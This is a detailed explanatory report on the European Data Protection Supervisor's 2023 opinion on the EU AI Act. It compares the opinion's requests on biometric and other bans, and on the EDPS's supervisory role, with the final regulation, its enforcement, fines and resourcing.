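# EDPS Opinion 44/2023 on the EU AI Act: what it asked for and what the final law did

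## The opinion and the negotiations it addressed

Opinion 44/2023 makes recommendations on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which governs how companies and public bodies in the EU develop, sell and use AI systems. It was written by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent EU authority for privacy and personal data. The Act was then still a draft, and EU lawmakers were entering the last stage of negotiations. The opinion is dated 23 October 2023, and the EDPS published it the next day with a press release, *EDPS' Final Recommendations on the AI Act*. Most of the recommendations concern the EDPS's own future work under the Act, supervising the AI that the EU's administration uses. Others concern bans on certain uses of AI, systems already in operation, and the rights of people whom AI systems affect.

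### The European Data Protection Supervisor

The EDPS has two main jobs, supervising and advising. As a supervisor, it checks how the EU institutions handle personal data. "EU institutions" here means the European Parliament, the Commission and the other large bodies, and the EU's many smaller offices and agencies, such as the police agency Europol and the border agency Frontex. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who became Supervisor in December 2019, gave an example in an interview, Confrontations Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor* (2023). Someone with a data protection problem at a Brussels shop or hotel goes to the Belgian authority, but someone with the same problem at the European Parliament or an EU agency goes to the EDPS.

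As an adviser, the EDPS comments on EU laws while the Commission, Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the Member States) are preparing them. Opinion 44/2023 is part of this advisory work. The EDPS also runs the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities. This secondary role explains one of the requests in the opinion.

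The EDPS's opinions on draft laws are not binding. Parliament and the Council adopt laws of this kind, on a proposal from the Commission, and Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 gives the EDPS only an advisory role in the process. As a supervisor, the EDPS has more power. It reprimanded Parliament over an election website after the 2019 European elections, as Wiewiórowski recalled in the same interview, but it could only try to persuade Parliament on the text of the AI Act. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Data protection watchdogs call for a ban on automated facial recognition*, still expected the EDPS's earlier advice on the Act to be influential, because the advisers also enforce data protection law.

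### The draft law and its timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 to regulate AI based on risk. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the law would prohibit certain particularly harmful practices, set requirements for high-risk systems and put only light transparency duties on some others. An AI system is high-risk either because of its use, such as sorting job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates.

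Most duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, called the "user" in the early drafts, uses the system. A notified body assesses certain high-risk systems before anyone uses them. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale or in use, and can order the provider to correct or withdraw them.

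The day after the proposal, the Commission asked the EDPS and the EDPB for a joint view, which they adopted on 18 June 2021 as the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). The two bodies supported having such a law and welcomed its extension to the EU institutions. They also wanted far wider bans, national data protection authorities as the supervisors in each country, and less influence for the Commission over the planned European AI Board. Wiewiórowski, who signed for the EDPS, said in the 2023 interview that he had at first been sceptical of the Act because the principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already applied to AI.

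After that, the Council and Parliament each worked out a position, and the two then met the Commission in trilogues, the closed negotiations in which the three institutions settle the final text of an EU law. The trilogue dates come from the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 24 November by its Presidency, the Member State that chairs Council meetings.

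| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 18 June 2021 | The EDPB and EDPS adopt Joint Opinion 5/2021 |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council unanimously adopts its position, the "general approach" |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position; the first trilogue follows the same day |
| 18 July 2023 | Second trilogue |
| 2–3 October 2023 | Third trilogue |
| 23 October 2023 | Date of EDPS Opinion 44/2023 |
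| 24 October 2023 | The EDPS publishes the opinion; fourth trilogue |
| 6 December 2023 | Fifth trilogue begins |
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council adopts it |
| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the Official Journal as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

The table's date for the political agreement comes from *Next steps for the AI Office* (2024) by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department. The tracking site Digital Policy Alert, which is the source for the two 2024 adoption dates, dates the agreement to 9 December.

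The EDPS therefore published its advice on the day of the fourth trilogue, which was late for that meeting. The Presidency had already consulted the Member States between 4 and 12 October and sent out its plan for the talks on 17 October, in a Council of the EU note (2023) with the same title as the November one. The opinion had a better chance of influencing the six weeks of drafting before the fifth trilogue.

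### What was still open

Much of the Act was no longer open to negotiation. By 25 September the technical teams had prepared long stretches of it for confirmation, including most of the articles on market surveillance and enforcement, according to an earlier Council of the EU note (2023) in the same series, though they had left some passages in brackets and set others aside for the politicians. The issues set aside included bans, police exceptions and governance. On 24 October the negotiators discussed all three without agreeing on any of them, but they did settle the method for deciding which systems count as high-risk.

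One of the hardest disputes concerned remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing features such as the face or gait with a database. The Commission had proposed to ban the police from doing this in "real time" in publicly accessible spaces, with a list of exceptions. The Council of the EU kept that design. It said in its press release *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) that its text clarified the purposes for which such use was strictly necessary, and that the police should exceptionally be allowed to use these systems for those purposes.

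Parliament instead removed every exception to the ban on real-time identification and widened the ban's scope. It also added a ban on "post" identification, which is done later on recorded footage. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's official summary of its position, mentions one exception to this second ban, which would let law enforcement search recordings to prosecute serious crimes if a judge had authorised it. Parliament's new prohibitions also covered predictive policing, emotion recognition in some settings, and other uses. The position passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, which gave Parliament's negotiators a strong mandate.

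In *Protecting Fundamental Rights in the Age of AI*, Florina Pop of the European Institute of Public Administration predicted that the ban on real-time identification would be contentious because the Member States wanted the police to have the technology. A month after the EDPS's opinion, Parliament and the Member States were still far apart. The Presidency's November note refers to the "very limited flexibilities of the Member States" on the bans. The Presidency proposed to accept a few of Parliament's additions in narrow form, to treat "post" identification as high-risk instead of banning it, and to let the police use real-time identification under added safeguards.

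The other dispute relevant to the opinion was over which EU body would coordinate how countries applied the Act. The Commission had proposed a European Artificial Intelligence Board. In 2021 the EDPB and EDPS objected that the Commission would belong to the Board, chair it and be able to veto its rules of procedure, which they thought incompatible with a body free of political influence. The Council kept the Board but gave it more autonomy and a stronger role. Parliament instead wanted an AI Office, an independent EU body in Brussels that would answer to Parliament and the Council. The Office would monitor whether countries applied the Act consistently, mediate when national authorities disagreed and coordinate joint investigations.

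The name "AI Office" can mislead later readers because it was used for two different bodies. Every request that the EDPS made about the AI Office concerned the independent body proposed by Parliament, with a management board on which national authorities would vote. On 28 November 2023, in a further Council of the EU note (2023), the Presidency proposed an AI Office inside the Commission that would deal mainly with general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. National authorities would still meet in the AI Board, with the composition that the Council had wanted. The lawmakers followed the Presidency's model and did not create the body in which the EDPS had asked for a vote. In the final law, the AI Office is the Commission's enforcement service for AI, and the AI Board is a committee of Member State representatives.

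### What the EDPS asked for

The account of the opinion's content here rests on the press release and on published summaries. The fullest summary is by a law firm, Crowell & Moring's *European Data Protection Supervisor Releases New Opinion* (2023). Two shorter ones appeared on the legal news site JD Supra and in Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted EDPS opinion on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*; both give 23 October as the day of publication, a day too early. Put together, the requests were these:

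- **Bans.** Prohibit uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks, such as automated recognition of people's features in public spaces.
- **The EDPS's own role.** Clarify its tasks and powers as AI supervisor of the EU institutions, and give it enough money and staff.
- **National supervisors.** Put data protection authorities in charge in the Member States, in cooperation with authorities that know the fields where people use AI.
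- **The AI Office.** Make it independent, give the EDPS full membership with a vote on its management board, and let the EDPS run its secretariat.
- **Existing systems.** Apply the Act to AI systems already in use, from the day it starts to apply.
- **Individuals.** Let people complain to an authority and go to court, with the EDPS competent for complaints about the EU institutions, and give them rights to human intervention and an explanation.
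- **Definitions.** Clarify terms such as "provider", count those who retrain a system as providers, and keep the exceptions to the high-risk category narrow.

The order of the list does not reflect the opinion's emphasis. The EDPS described the opinion as specific suggestions about its future tasks, and Crowell & Moring likewise report a focus on the institutional, legal and technical side of the EDPS's role. The bans drew attention, and Wiewiórowski repeated his call for them in the press release, but on this subject the EDPS mostly restated the 2021 joint opinion, which the press release mentions. It also responded to the texts that Parliament and the Council had produced since then. Digital Policy Alert quotes its warning that the exceptions in those texts could "jeopardise the implementation of the safeguards".

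Many of the other requests also dated from 2021, when the EDPB and EDPS asked for more resources, for data protection authorities as national supervisors, for an end to the special treatment of older systems, and, in general terms, for rights and remedies for individuals. The requests about the AI Office were new, since nobody had proposed such an office in 2021. The point about retraining was also new. JD Supra connects it with foundation models, which are large models that other developers adapt for their own products.

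Two and a half years before the opinion, the Commission had already proposed making the EDPS the AI supervisor of the EU institutions, so the opinion was not a bid for that role. Article 63(6) of the 2021 proposal, which the EDPB and EDPS quote in their joint opinion, provided that the EDPS "shall act as market surveillance authority" for the institutions. Both bodies welcomed this at the time, and the EDPS welcomed it again in 2023, along with its designation as a notified body.

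The wording of Article 63 left the EDPS's job vague. The EU's general rules on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, are written with products in mind, and the tasks in them include physical and laboratory checks on samples. The joint opinion raises the question of whether the EDPS was to be a full market surveillance authority in that sense, and how a data protection office could take on such work without neglecting its existing duties. In October 2023 the EDPS was still asking for its role, tasks and powers to be clarified. By then the technical teams had largely prepared Article 63, among others, for confirmation, so the text on the opinion's main subject was already close to final.

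Recital 180, in the Act's introductory text, mentions the joint opinion of 18 June 2021 but not Opinion 44/2023. The recital concerns the formal consultation under Article 42 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, for which the Commission had requested the joint opinion. The EDPS issued Opinion 44/2023 on its own initiative, which probably explains the omission. The omission does not show whether the negotiators took the advice into account.

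## The request to ban remote biometric identification and other uses

A company may sell a high-risk AI system in the EU once the system meets the Act's requirements. For a prohibited use, no amount of compliance work helps. The EDPS thought that the drafts treated several uses as high-risk that the Act ought to prohibit. A legal blog post, *EDPS Opinion on AI Act proposal* (2023), lists four of them, and Crowell & Moring mention a fifth, the last one here:

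- any type of social scoring
- automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, including faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and keystrokes
- inferring people's emotions, except in specified cases for health or research
- using biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or any other ground on which the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination
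- assessing individuals' risk of offending for law enforcement

The EDPS asked for a ban because these uses intrude deeply into people's lives and affect human dignity. The high-risk rules deal with things like data quality and human oversight, which can make a face recognition system more accurate. They don't remove the EDPS's objections, because an accurate system still tracks everyone who crosses a public square.

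According to the academic chapter *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the four bans in the Commission's 2021 proposal covered subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, certain kinds of social scoring and certain police uses of real-time biometric identification. The final Act has more bans. According to the chapter, the EDPS and the EDPB, along with campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now, played an important role in safeguarding fundamental rights. Article 5 of the final Act contains a narrower version of every ban the EDPS requested.

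### Scoring, sorting, emotions and crime prediction

Article 5(1)(c) prohibits social scoring by companies as well as public bodies. The ban applies only if a system rates people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personality, and the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated context, unjustified, or out of proportion to the behaviour. A town that moved families down a nursery waiting list because of their parking fines would probably break this rule. A bank could probably still judge loan applicants on past repayments, because the Act's recitals exempt lawful evaluations for a specific purpose. The EDPS wanted a ban without any test of harm, but how much further that would have gone depends on what counts as social scoring.

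The ban on biometric categorisation in Article 5(1)(g) covers systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It omits gender, age and disability, although the Charter forbids discrimination on all three. The ban therefore doesn't cover a billboard that guesses whether a passer-by is a man or a woman to choose an advert, which the EDPS would have prohibited. The article also exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The recitals give the harmless example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, but the exemption's wording is much broader.

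The EDPS wanted a general ban on emotion recognition, with exceptions for health and research. Article 5(1)(f) bans inferring emotions only at work and in education, and allows it there for medical or safety reasons. Systems built solely for scientific research are outside the Act. The lawmakers' own reasoning would support a wider ban. Recital 44 refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition systems, because the way people express emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even in the same person over time. That problem is no smaller at a border crossing or in a police interview. The recital justifies the narrower ban by the imbalance of power between employer and worker or school and pupil, but the police have at least as much power over a suspect.

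Article 5(1)(d) prohibits **crime prediction** systems that assess a person's risk of committing an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. Recital 42 bases this ban on the presumption of innocence, and lists nationality, number of children, debts and type of car among the things that should not be used to judge someone a likely offender. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out that the provision does not outlaw all crime prediction, and that these supporting tools are classed as high-risk instead of banned. The ban also does not cover software that looks for suspicious transactions or likely smuggling routes without profiling individuals.

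Governments regarded these limits as a success. A Council of the EU note of 26 January 2024, in which the Presidency recommended the deal to the Member States, calls the ban on biometric sorting "very limited" and the one on predictive policing "limited and targeted". It adds that the other systems for sorting people and reading emotions went onto the high-risk list, with some further limits on their scope. The EDPS had called high-risk treatment too weak for these systems.

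### Live camera feeds

The clause on biometric identification, Article 5(1)(h), prohibits the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Almost every term in it narrows the ban:

- **Use.** Companies may still sell these systems. The four bans described above cover sale as well as use.
- **Real-time.** The system captures, compares and identifies without significant delay. Short delays still count as real-time, so the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few moments.
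- **Identification.** Software that picks out a way of walking without naming anyone is not covered, though the EDPS's wording would probably have caught it.
- **Law enforcement.** The ban covers the police and anyone acting on their behalf, but not a business acting for itself.

"Publicly accessible" is the one broad term. It includes privately owned places such as shops and stations, whether or not people need a ticket.

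The police may still use live identification when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to look for a suspect in a serious crime, provided that the offence is listed in Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The lawmakers based that list on the 32 offences covered by the European arrest warrant.

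Before a search, the police must assess its impact on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They also need permission from a judge or an independent administrative authority, which must check that the search is necessary, proportionate and limited in time, area and the people sought. In an urgent case, the police can start first and request permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The system may only be used to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and no decision that harms someone legally may be based on its output alone.

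A Member State must pass its own rules before its police can use any of the exceptions, according to the full article on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It may allow only some of the three purposes, or none, and it may adopt stricter laws. The police must report each use to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority, and the Commission publishes yearly figures without sensitive operational details.

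The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, whichever body uses them. Denmark, and to some extent Ireland, are exempt from the law enforcement bans because of their special position on EU police cooperation. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, explains that these bans rest on the EU's power over data protection, while the rest of Article 5 rests on its power over the internal market. The two countries' exemptions follow from the data protection basis.

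Governments argued for the exceptions with their police in mind. Recital 33 states that in a few narrowly defined situations, the public interest outweighs the risks. That argument is easy to understand when a child has just disappeared. The lawmakers also acknowledged the harm in Recital 32, which says that live identification may affect the private life of a large part of the population, create a feeling of constant surveillance and discourage people from assembling, and that its errors can be discriminatory.

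The EDPS objected that some intrusions are unacceptable in themselves, and the way the technology works gives this some support. To find one suspect in a crowd, the system has to scan everybody in it. A judge authorises the search for a particular suspect, but the intrusion falls mostly on other people. Limits on time and area reduce the number of people scanned, which makes this use meaningfully different from permanent surveillance. They do less to limit the equipment, which a city has to buy and install before any emergency in which it may lawfully use it.

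### Searches of recordings

The final Act treats later searches of recorded footage as high-risk, although Parliament had wanted to ban them. Article 26(10), which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces in full, sets special conditions for the police. These are looser than the conditions for live feeds in almost every respect.

| | Live feeds (Article 5) | Recordings (Article 26(10)) |
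|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited, with exceptions | Allowed, with conditions |
| National law | Needed before any use | Not needed, but may be stricter |
| Suspects | Listed serious offences only | Any criminal offence |
| Who gives permission | A judge or an independent authority | A judge or an authority subject to judicial review |
| When | Before use, or within 24 hours if urgent | Before use, or within 48 hours |
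| Searches without permission | None | First identification of a potential suspect |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The exception for a first identification may matter most in practice. If a camera has filmed a burglar the police cannot identify, they can run the face through a database without permission, as long as objective facts link that person to the offence. They need permission to search for someone who is already a suspect or has been convicted.

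Every police search of recordings must be linked to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person. The police must document each search in the police file and report to the authorities once a year. If the authority refuses permission, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

Recital 32 suggests that lawmakers were stricter about live feeds because the effects are immediate and there is little chance to check or correct a match. That is a reasonable point about errors, but it does not answer the privacy objection. A month of recordings can show which clinic, mosque or demonstration someone went to, while a live alert shows where they are now. According to the blog post, the EDPS's request did not distinguish between live and recorded images.

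Article 26 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it by 16 months for this kind of system, to the date in the last row of the table. Until then, police searches of recordings remain subject to the EU's data protection rules for law enforcement, but not to the Act's permission procedure.

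### One city, three searches

Suppose the police in a city have a photograph of a murder suspect and want to run it against the live cameras at the main station, then against last week's recordings. Meanwhile, a shopping centre across the road uses its own face recognition to spot people it has banned for shoplifting.

The ban the EDPS requested would, as reported, have covered any automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, regardless of who used it or when they examined the footage.

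Under the final law, the police can run the live search only if the country has passed a law allowing it for this purpose. Murder is on the Annex II list of crimes that qualify, but the police still need a judge's permission, and the search has to stay within set limits, such as this station for the next two days. They could not run a live search for a shoplifter, because shoplifting is not on the list.

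The search of last week's recordings is lawful under the Act unless the Member State has adopted a stricter rule. From December 2027 the police will need permission because they already have a suspect, but they can ask for it up to 48 hours later without showing that the case was urgent.

The shopping centre does not come under the Article 5 ban because it is acting on its own behalf. Its system is high-risk, so the Act's main requirements will apply to it from December 2027 at the earliest. The stronger obstacle is the GDPR, which prohibits processing biometric data to identify people, with limited exceptions. According to Recital 39, national data protection authorities have already used the GDPR to prohibit remote biometric identification outside law enforcement. The centre may well have to switch its system off under the GDPR, which was already in force when the AI Act was proposed.

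### After the bans took effect

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, to the EU institutions as well as everyone else. Before that date, the EDPS's Secretary-General met the heads of administration of all the institutions to warn them about prohibited practices, according to slides from the EDPS's *Engineering Data Protection in the wake of AI* (2025). A formal letter followed. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech to members of the European Parliament, Wiewiórowski (2026) said the letter asked the institutions to check their AI practices against the bans, stop any prohibited ones immediately and report back. None reported any prohibited practices.

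This is weak evidence that there were none. The institutions assessed themselves, and the slides describe the request as an "informal and high-level mapping". The institutions also had to interpret new and disputed terms. The Commission published its guidelines on the bans only on 4 February 2025, and the EDPS had told it where the definitions could be clearer. Even an accurate answer would cover only what Article 5 prohibits. For example, an institution that used AI to read emotions outside work and education could truthfully have reported nothing, although the EDPS had wanted that use banned in 2023.

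There has been little enforcement elsewhere to compare this with. About a year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them, and described enforcement powers as scattered among many authorities. The Commission has to review the list of bans every year. In one review, summarised on a Portuguese government site as *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, it said it was too early to judge whether to add more, partly because nobody had reported a breach. The enforcement rules did not yet apply at that point, so the lack of reports meant little.

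The Digital Omnibus added two bans to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these rules by supplying a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce such material.

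The European Union justified the additions partly by citing the victims' human dignity, which was also one of the EDPS's grounds for the bans it requested in 2023. The Omnibus did not change the Article 5 clauses on biometrics, emotion recognition, social scoring and crime prediction.

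## The EDPS as supervisor of AI in the EU institutions

The AI Act makes the EDPS the supervisor of AI in the EU institutions, which is why it asked them about prohibited practices. According to Crowell & Moring, the EDPS used Opinion 44/2023 to welcome its proposed designation as notified body, market surveillance authority, and competent authority for the institutions' development, provision and use of AI. In the EDPS press release, Wiewiórowski called it his duty to ensure that these tasks were "clearly spelled out".

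### Tasks and powers

All three designations are in the final Act. Article 70(9) makes the EDPS the competent authority for the EU institutions, Article 74(9) makes it their market surveillance authority, and Article 43(1) has it act as a notified body. Article 3(48) supplies most of the detail by providing that, for AI systems that EU institutions put into service or use, every reference in the Act to a national competent authority or market surveillance authority counts as a reference to the EDPS.

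That is much clearer than the 2021 draft. The EDPS has the same powers as a national authority, unless the Act provides otherwise. But lawmakers wrote most of those powers for authorities that supervise companies in a market, and the EU institutions mostly don't sell anything, so someone has to work out how each rule applies to them. The EDPS was still doing this analysis in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

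The one exception to the EDPS's authority is the Court of Justice "acting in its judicial capacity", under the current text of Article 74(9) as given in the European Commission's *Article 74*. The EDPS could inspect a tool that the Court's personnel department uses to sort job applications, but not one that judges use to research a case.

The 2021 joint opinion had asked whether the EDPS would be a full market surveillance authority, and the final law makes it one. *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration*, the EDPS's March 2026 strategy document (known as the Compass), sets out its powers. The EDPS can demand documents, enter premises, inspect them without warning, restrict or withdraw a system, and impose penalties. Article 74(12) also gives it full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data the provider used to train and test it.

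Source code is harder to get. Under Article 74(13), the EDPS must give reasons for its request, and it gets access only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and audits it can do with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

### A seat without a vote

The EDPS did much worse on the AI Office. It asked for a vote on the management board and for the secretariat, and got neither. The EDPS (2023) argued that running the EDPB's secretariat had brought "substantial savings and synergies". It also insisted that the office be independent. According to Conventus Law, the EDPS saw this as a condition for stronger enforcement.

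Lawmakers never created that office, so the nearest equivalent to the seat is a place on the AI Board. Article 65(2) gives each Member State a representative on the Board and makes the EDPS an observer. The Act assigns the Board's secretariat to the Commission's AI Office.

There is a case for making the EDPS an observer on the Board, since it doesn't represent a Member State. The Board is also mainly advisory, and an observer can still try to persuade it. The EDPS attends the Board's sub-groups on standards, high-risk systems, prohibitions and law enforcement. It is a full member of the sub-group for market surveillance, where the authorities that carry out inspections coordinate their work.

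Having no vote on the Board still puts the EDPS at a disadvantage. When it advises the institutions on the Act, it has to take account of guidance from the Board and from the Commission, which it supervises.

### A face recognition system from purchase to fine

An EU agency wants cameras at its entrance that compare visitors' faces with photographs of people it has barred from the building. This is remote biometric identification, but the agency is not using it for law enforcement, so the ban in Article 5 does not apply. The system is high-risk. The company that develops it is the provider, and the agency is the deployer. The agency buys it in 2028, after the high-risk requirements have started to apply to such systems.

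The first step is an assessment before use, for which the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out two routes. A company that has fully applied the relevant European technical standards may either assess its own system or go to a notified body. If there are no such standards or official substitutes, or the company has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. It could choose any notified body for a sale to a shopping centre, but for a sale to an EU agency it must use the EDPS, which examines the company's quality management and the system's technical documentation.

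A year later, it emerges that guards have been turning visitors away because of false matches, and that most of those visitors belong to one ethnic group. The EDPS now acts as market surveillance authority. It can arrive at the agency unannounced, see how the guards use the system, and get the training and test data from the company. If it still can't explain the errors, it can ask for the source code. It can also have the system corrected or withdrawn.

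If the EDPS also finds that the agency ignored the instructions for use and let guards act on unchecked matches, it can fine the agency up to €750,000 under Article 100. If the agency had also been using the cameras to read its employees' emotions, which is a prohibited practice, the limit would be €1.5 million. *Article 100*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the EDPS must consider, including how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what its consequences were.

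Article 99 sets much higher limits for companies. The limits for the institutions are those in DATUREX's *Art. 100 AI Act*.

| Breach | Companies (Article 99) | EU institutions (Article 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | €1.5 million |
| Other obligations | €15 million or 3% | €750,000 |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | No separate limit |

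For large companies the higher of the two figures applies, so the difference can be far greater than the table shows. DATUREX, a German data protection firm, says the limits are lower for the institutions because taxpayers fund them. A fine on an agency takes public money rather than profit, and its management would probably worry more about an order to switch the cameras off. The comparison with companies is also a little unfair, because Article 99 lets each Member State decide whether and how far its own public bodies can be fined.

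The bigger gap is that Article 100 covers only EU institutions, not the company that made the system. If the fault lay in the software, any fine on that company would apparently have to come from a national authority under Article 99, even though the EDPS had certified the system and investigated it.

The EDPS's power to impose fines has applied since 2 August 2025, but the EDPS says its enforcement powers under the Act as a whole start in August 2026. It can enforce little beyond the bans and the transparency duties until December 2027, when the requirements for biometric and other listed high-risk uses begin.

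### Certifying a system and then policing it

If the system was already biased when the EDPS assessed it, the EDPS would have to conclude that its own assessment had missed the problem, which would give it a reason to blame the guards for the false matches at the entrance.

In the Compass, the EDPS admits that holding both roles "poses additional challenges". It promises internal safeguards, a transparent procedure for certification decisions and appeals, and, "when required", functional separation. This generally means that different people within the same organisation do the two jobs under separate instructions. The Compass sets this as an aim for 2026 and 2027 and does not describe a finished arrangement.

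Under Article 43(1), the market surveillance authority also acts as notified body for biometric systems meant for law enforcement, immigration and asylum authorities, so the EDPS is not alone in holding both roles. Combining them has some advantages, since a company cannot shop around for a lenient assessor, fewer outsiders see sensitive systems, and inspectors can draw on what the assessors learned. The overlap is also limited, because only biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition systems can need assessment by a notified body. For other listed uses, such as recruitment, the provider assesses its own system, so the EDPS has no earlier decision to defend when it inspects one.

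This remedy seems weak for the biometric systems, however, which are among the most intrusive that an institution can lawfully use. The person checking the certificate works for the authority that issued it, and although separate teams help, they still report to the same Supervisor.

The EDPS is also the institutions' data protection authority. It set up an AI unit in October 2024, and Wiewiórowski told members of the European Parliament that the unit is organisationally independent of the staff who handle data protection. However, the same unit is preparing both to certify AI systems and to police them, and the conflict between those two roles is more serious than the one between AI supervision and data protection.

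Data protection and AI supervision conflict less because neither side has to judge the other's work, but they can still reach different results. In the entrance example, the AI unit might certify the cameras as accurate and well documented, while the data protection staff decide that the agency has no legal basis for scanning every visitor's face. Both could be right, and the agency would have to remove the cameras.

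The two sides also need rules for sharing information. Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents about high-risk systems from the market surveillance authority. The EDPS has published its list of such bodies for the EU institutions, naming itself in its data protection role, the European Ombudsman, and the EU's authority for European political parties and foundations. One part of the EDPS can therefore formally request documents from another. Wiewiórowski said the EDPS was considering changing its rules of procedure to govern this, so that each role stays independent and confidential information goes only where it is needed.

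The EDPS also uses AI, and the Act applies to it as to any other EU body. Article 74(9) exempts the Court of Justice from EDPS market surveillance but does not exempt the EDPS itself, so the EDPS is its own market surveillance authority.

### Which systems the institutions use

The letter sent to the institutions in early 2025 about prohibited practices also included questions about high-risk systems, according to the EDPS (2025) slides. The answers led to the EDPS's *High-Risk AI Systems Mapping Report in European Institutions, Agencies and Bodies* (2025), published on 4 December. According to EU Law Live's *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems*, the mapping was one of the first by any market surveillance authority under the Act.

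In its mapping, the EDPS found more than a hundred AI systems in use or under development. The institutions use AI more often than they develop it, and most rely on ready-made products from outside. Generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, is the most common kind overall, but other types of machine learning are more common among the potentially high-risk systems (EDPS, 2025).

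High-risk uses are concentrated in employment and recruitment, including systems that match people to jobs, and in the EU's Area of Freedom, Security and Justice, which covers policing, borders, asylum and the courts. EDPS staff have made study visits to Frontex and Europol to prepare.

The figure of a hundred is probably a minimum, because taking part was voluntary, the institutions described their own systems, and they cannot report tools they don't know about. The EDPS notes in its annual report that staff use ChatGPT and Gemini for work, in some cases without permission. The Compass describes the task ahead as supervising "hundreds of AI systems" across about 80 institutions.

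The classification of the systems is also uncertain. The EDPS calls the results preliminary and the systems only "potentially" high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system in a high-risk area as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does a narrow clerical task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. The institutions reported little profiling. That may be accurate, but only an inspection could confirm it, and an institution that overlooks profiling in its own system may also wrongly conclude that the system is exempt.

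For these reasons, the mapping is more useful for deciding where to look first than for measuring how much high-risk AI there is. It is also becoming outdated, as the institutions have since told the EDPS that they are exploring agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

The Compass uses the term "hybrid" for cases in which a system does not belong to the EU institutions alone, such as when Member States supply the data and an EU institution runs the system. If national border guards upload photographs and an EU agency's software matches them, a false match could come from a blurred photograph or from a fault in the software. A national authority supervises the border guards and the EDPS supervises the agency, so neither might be able to investigate the whole error. The EDPS says that these cases need legal clarification. They matter because many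 of them are probably in policing and border control, where high-risk uses are concentrated.

### Staff, money and the sandbox

In 2023 the EDPS asked for enough money and staff to do the job. It has received more of both, but much less than it wanted. Its budget for 2025 was about €27 million, 11% more than the year before, largely because of its new work on AI and cybersecurity. The request and the result for 2026 were further apart:

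| | Requested for 2026 | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Additional posts | 26 | 12, of which 5 for the EDPB |
| Contract agents | – | 5 |
| Budget increase | 27% | 13.7% |

That leaves seven new permanent posts for the EDPS proper, some of which may not be for AI. The cuts came from the Commission and the Council, both of which the EDPS supervises. The EDPS attributes the cuts to general savings across the EU administration, and there is no need to suspect a worse motive. Still, a supervisor is in a weak position when its budget depends partly on the bodies it inspects. Parliament has been more helpful, and Wiewiórowski thanked it for making it possible to recruit for the AI unit.

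The EDPS is limited by staffing as well as money. It spent only about 90% of its staff budget in 2025, partly because it had more vacant posts than expected. The AI unit needs people who can both audit a machine learning system and read a regulation. The Compass nevertheless lists resources among its main challenges and says effective supervision depends on securing them.

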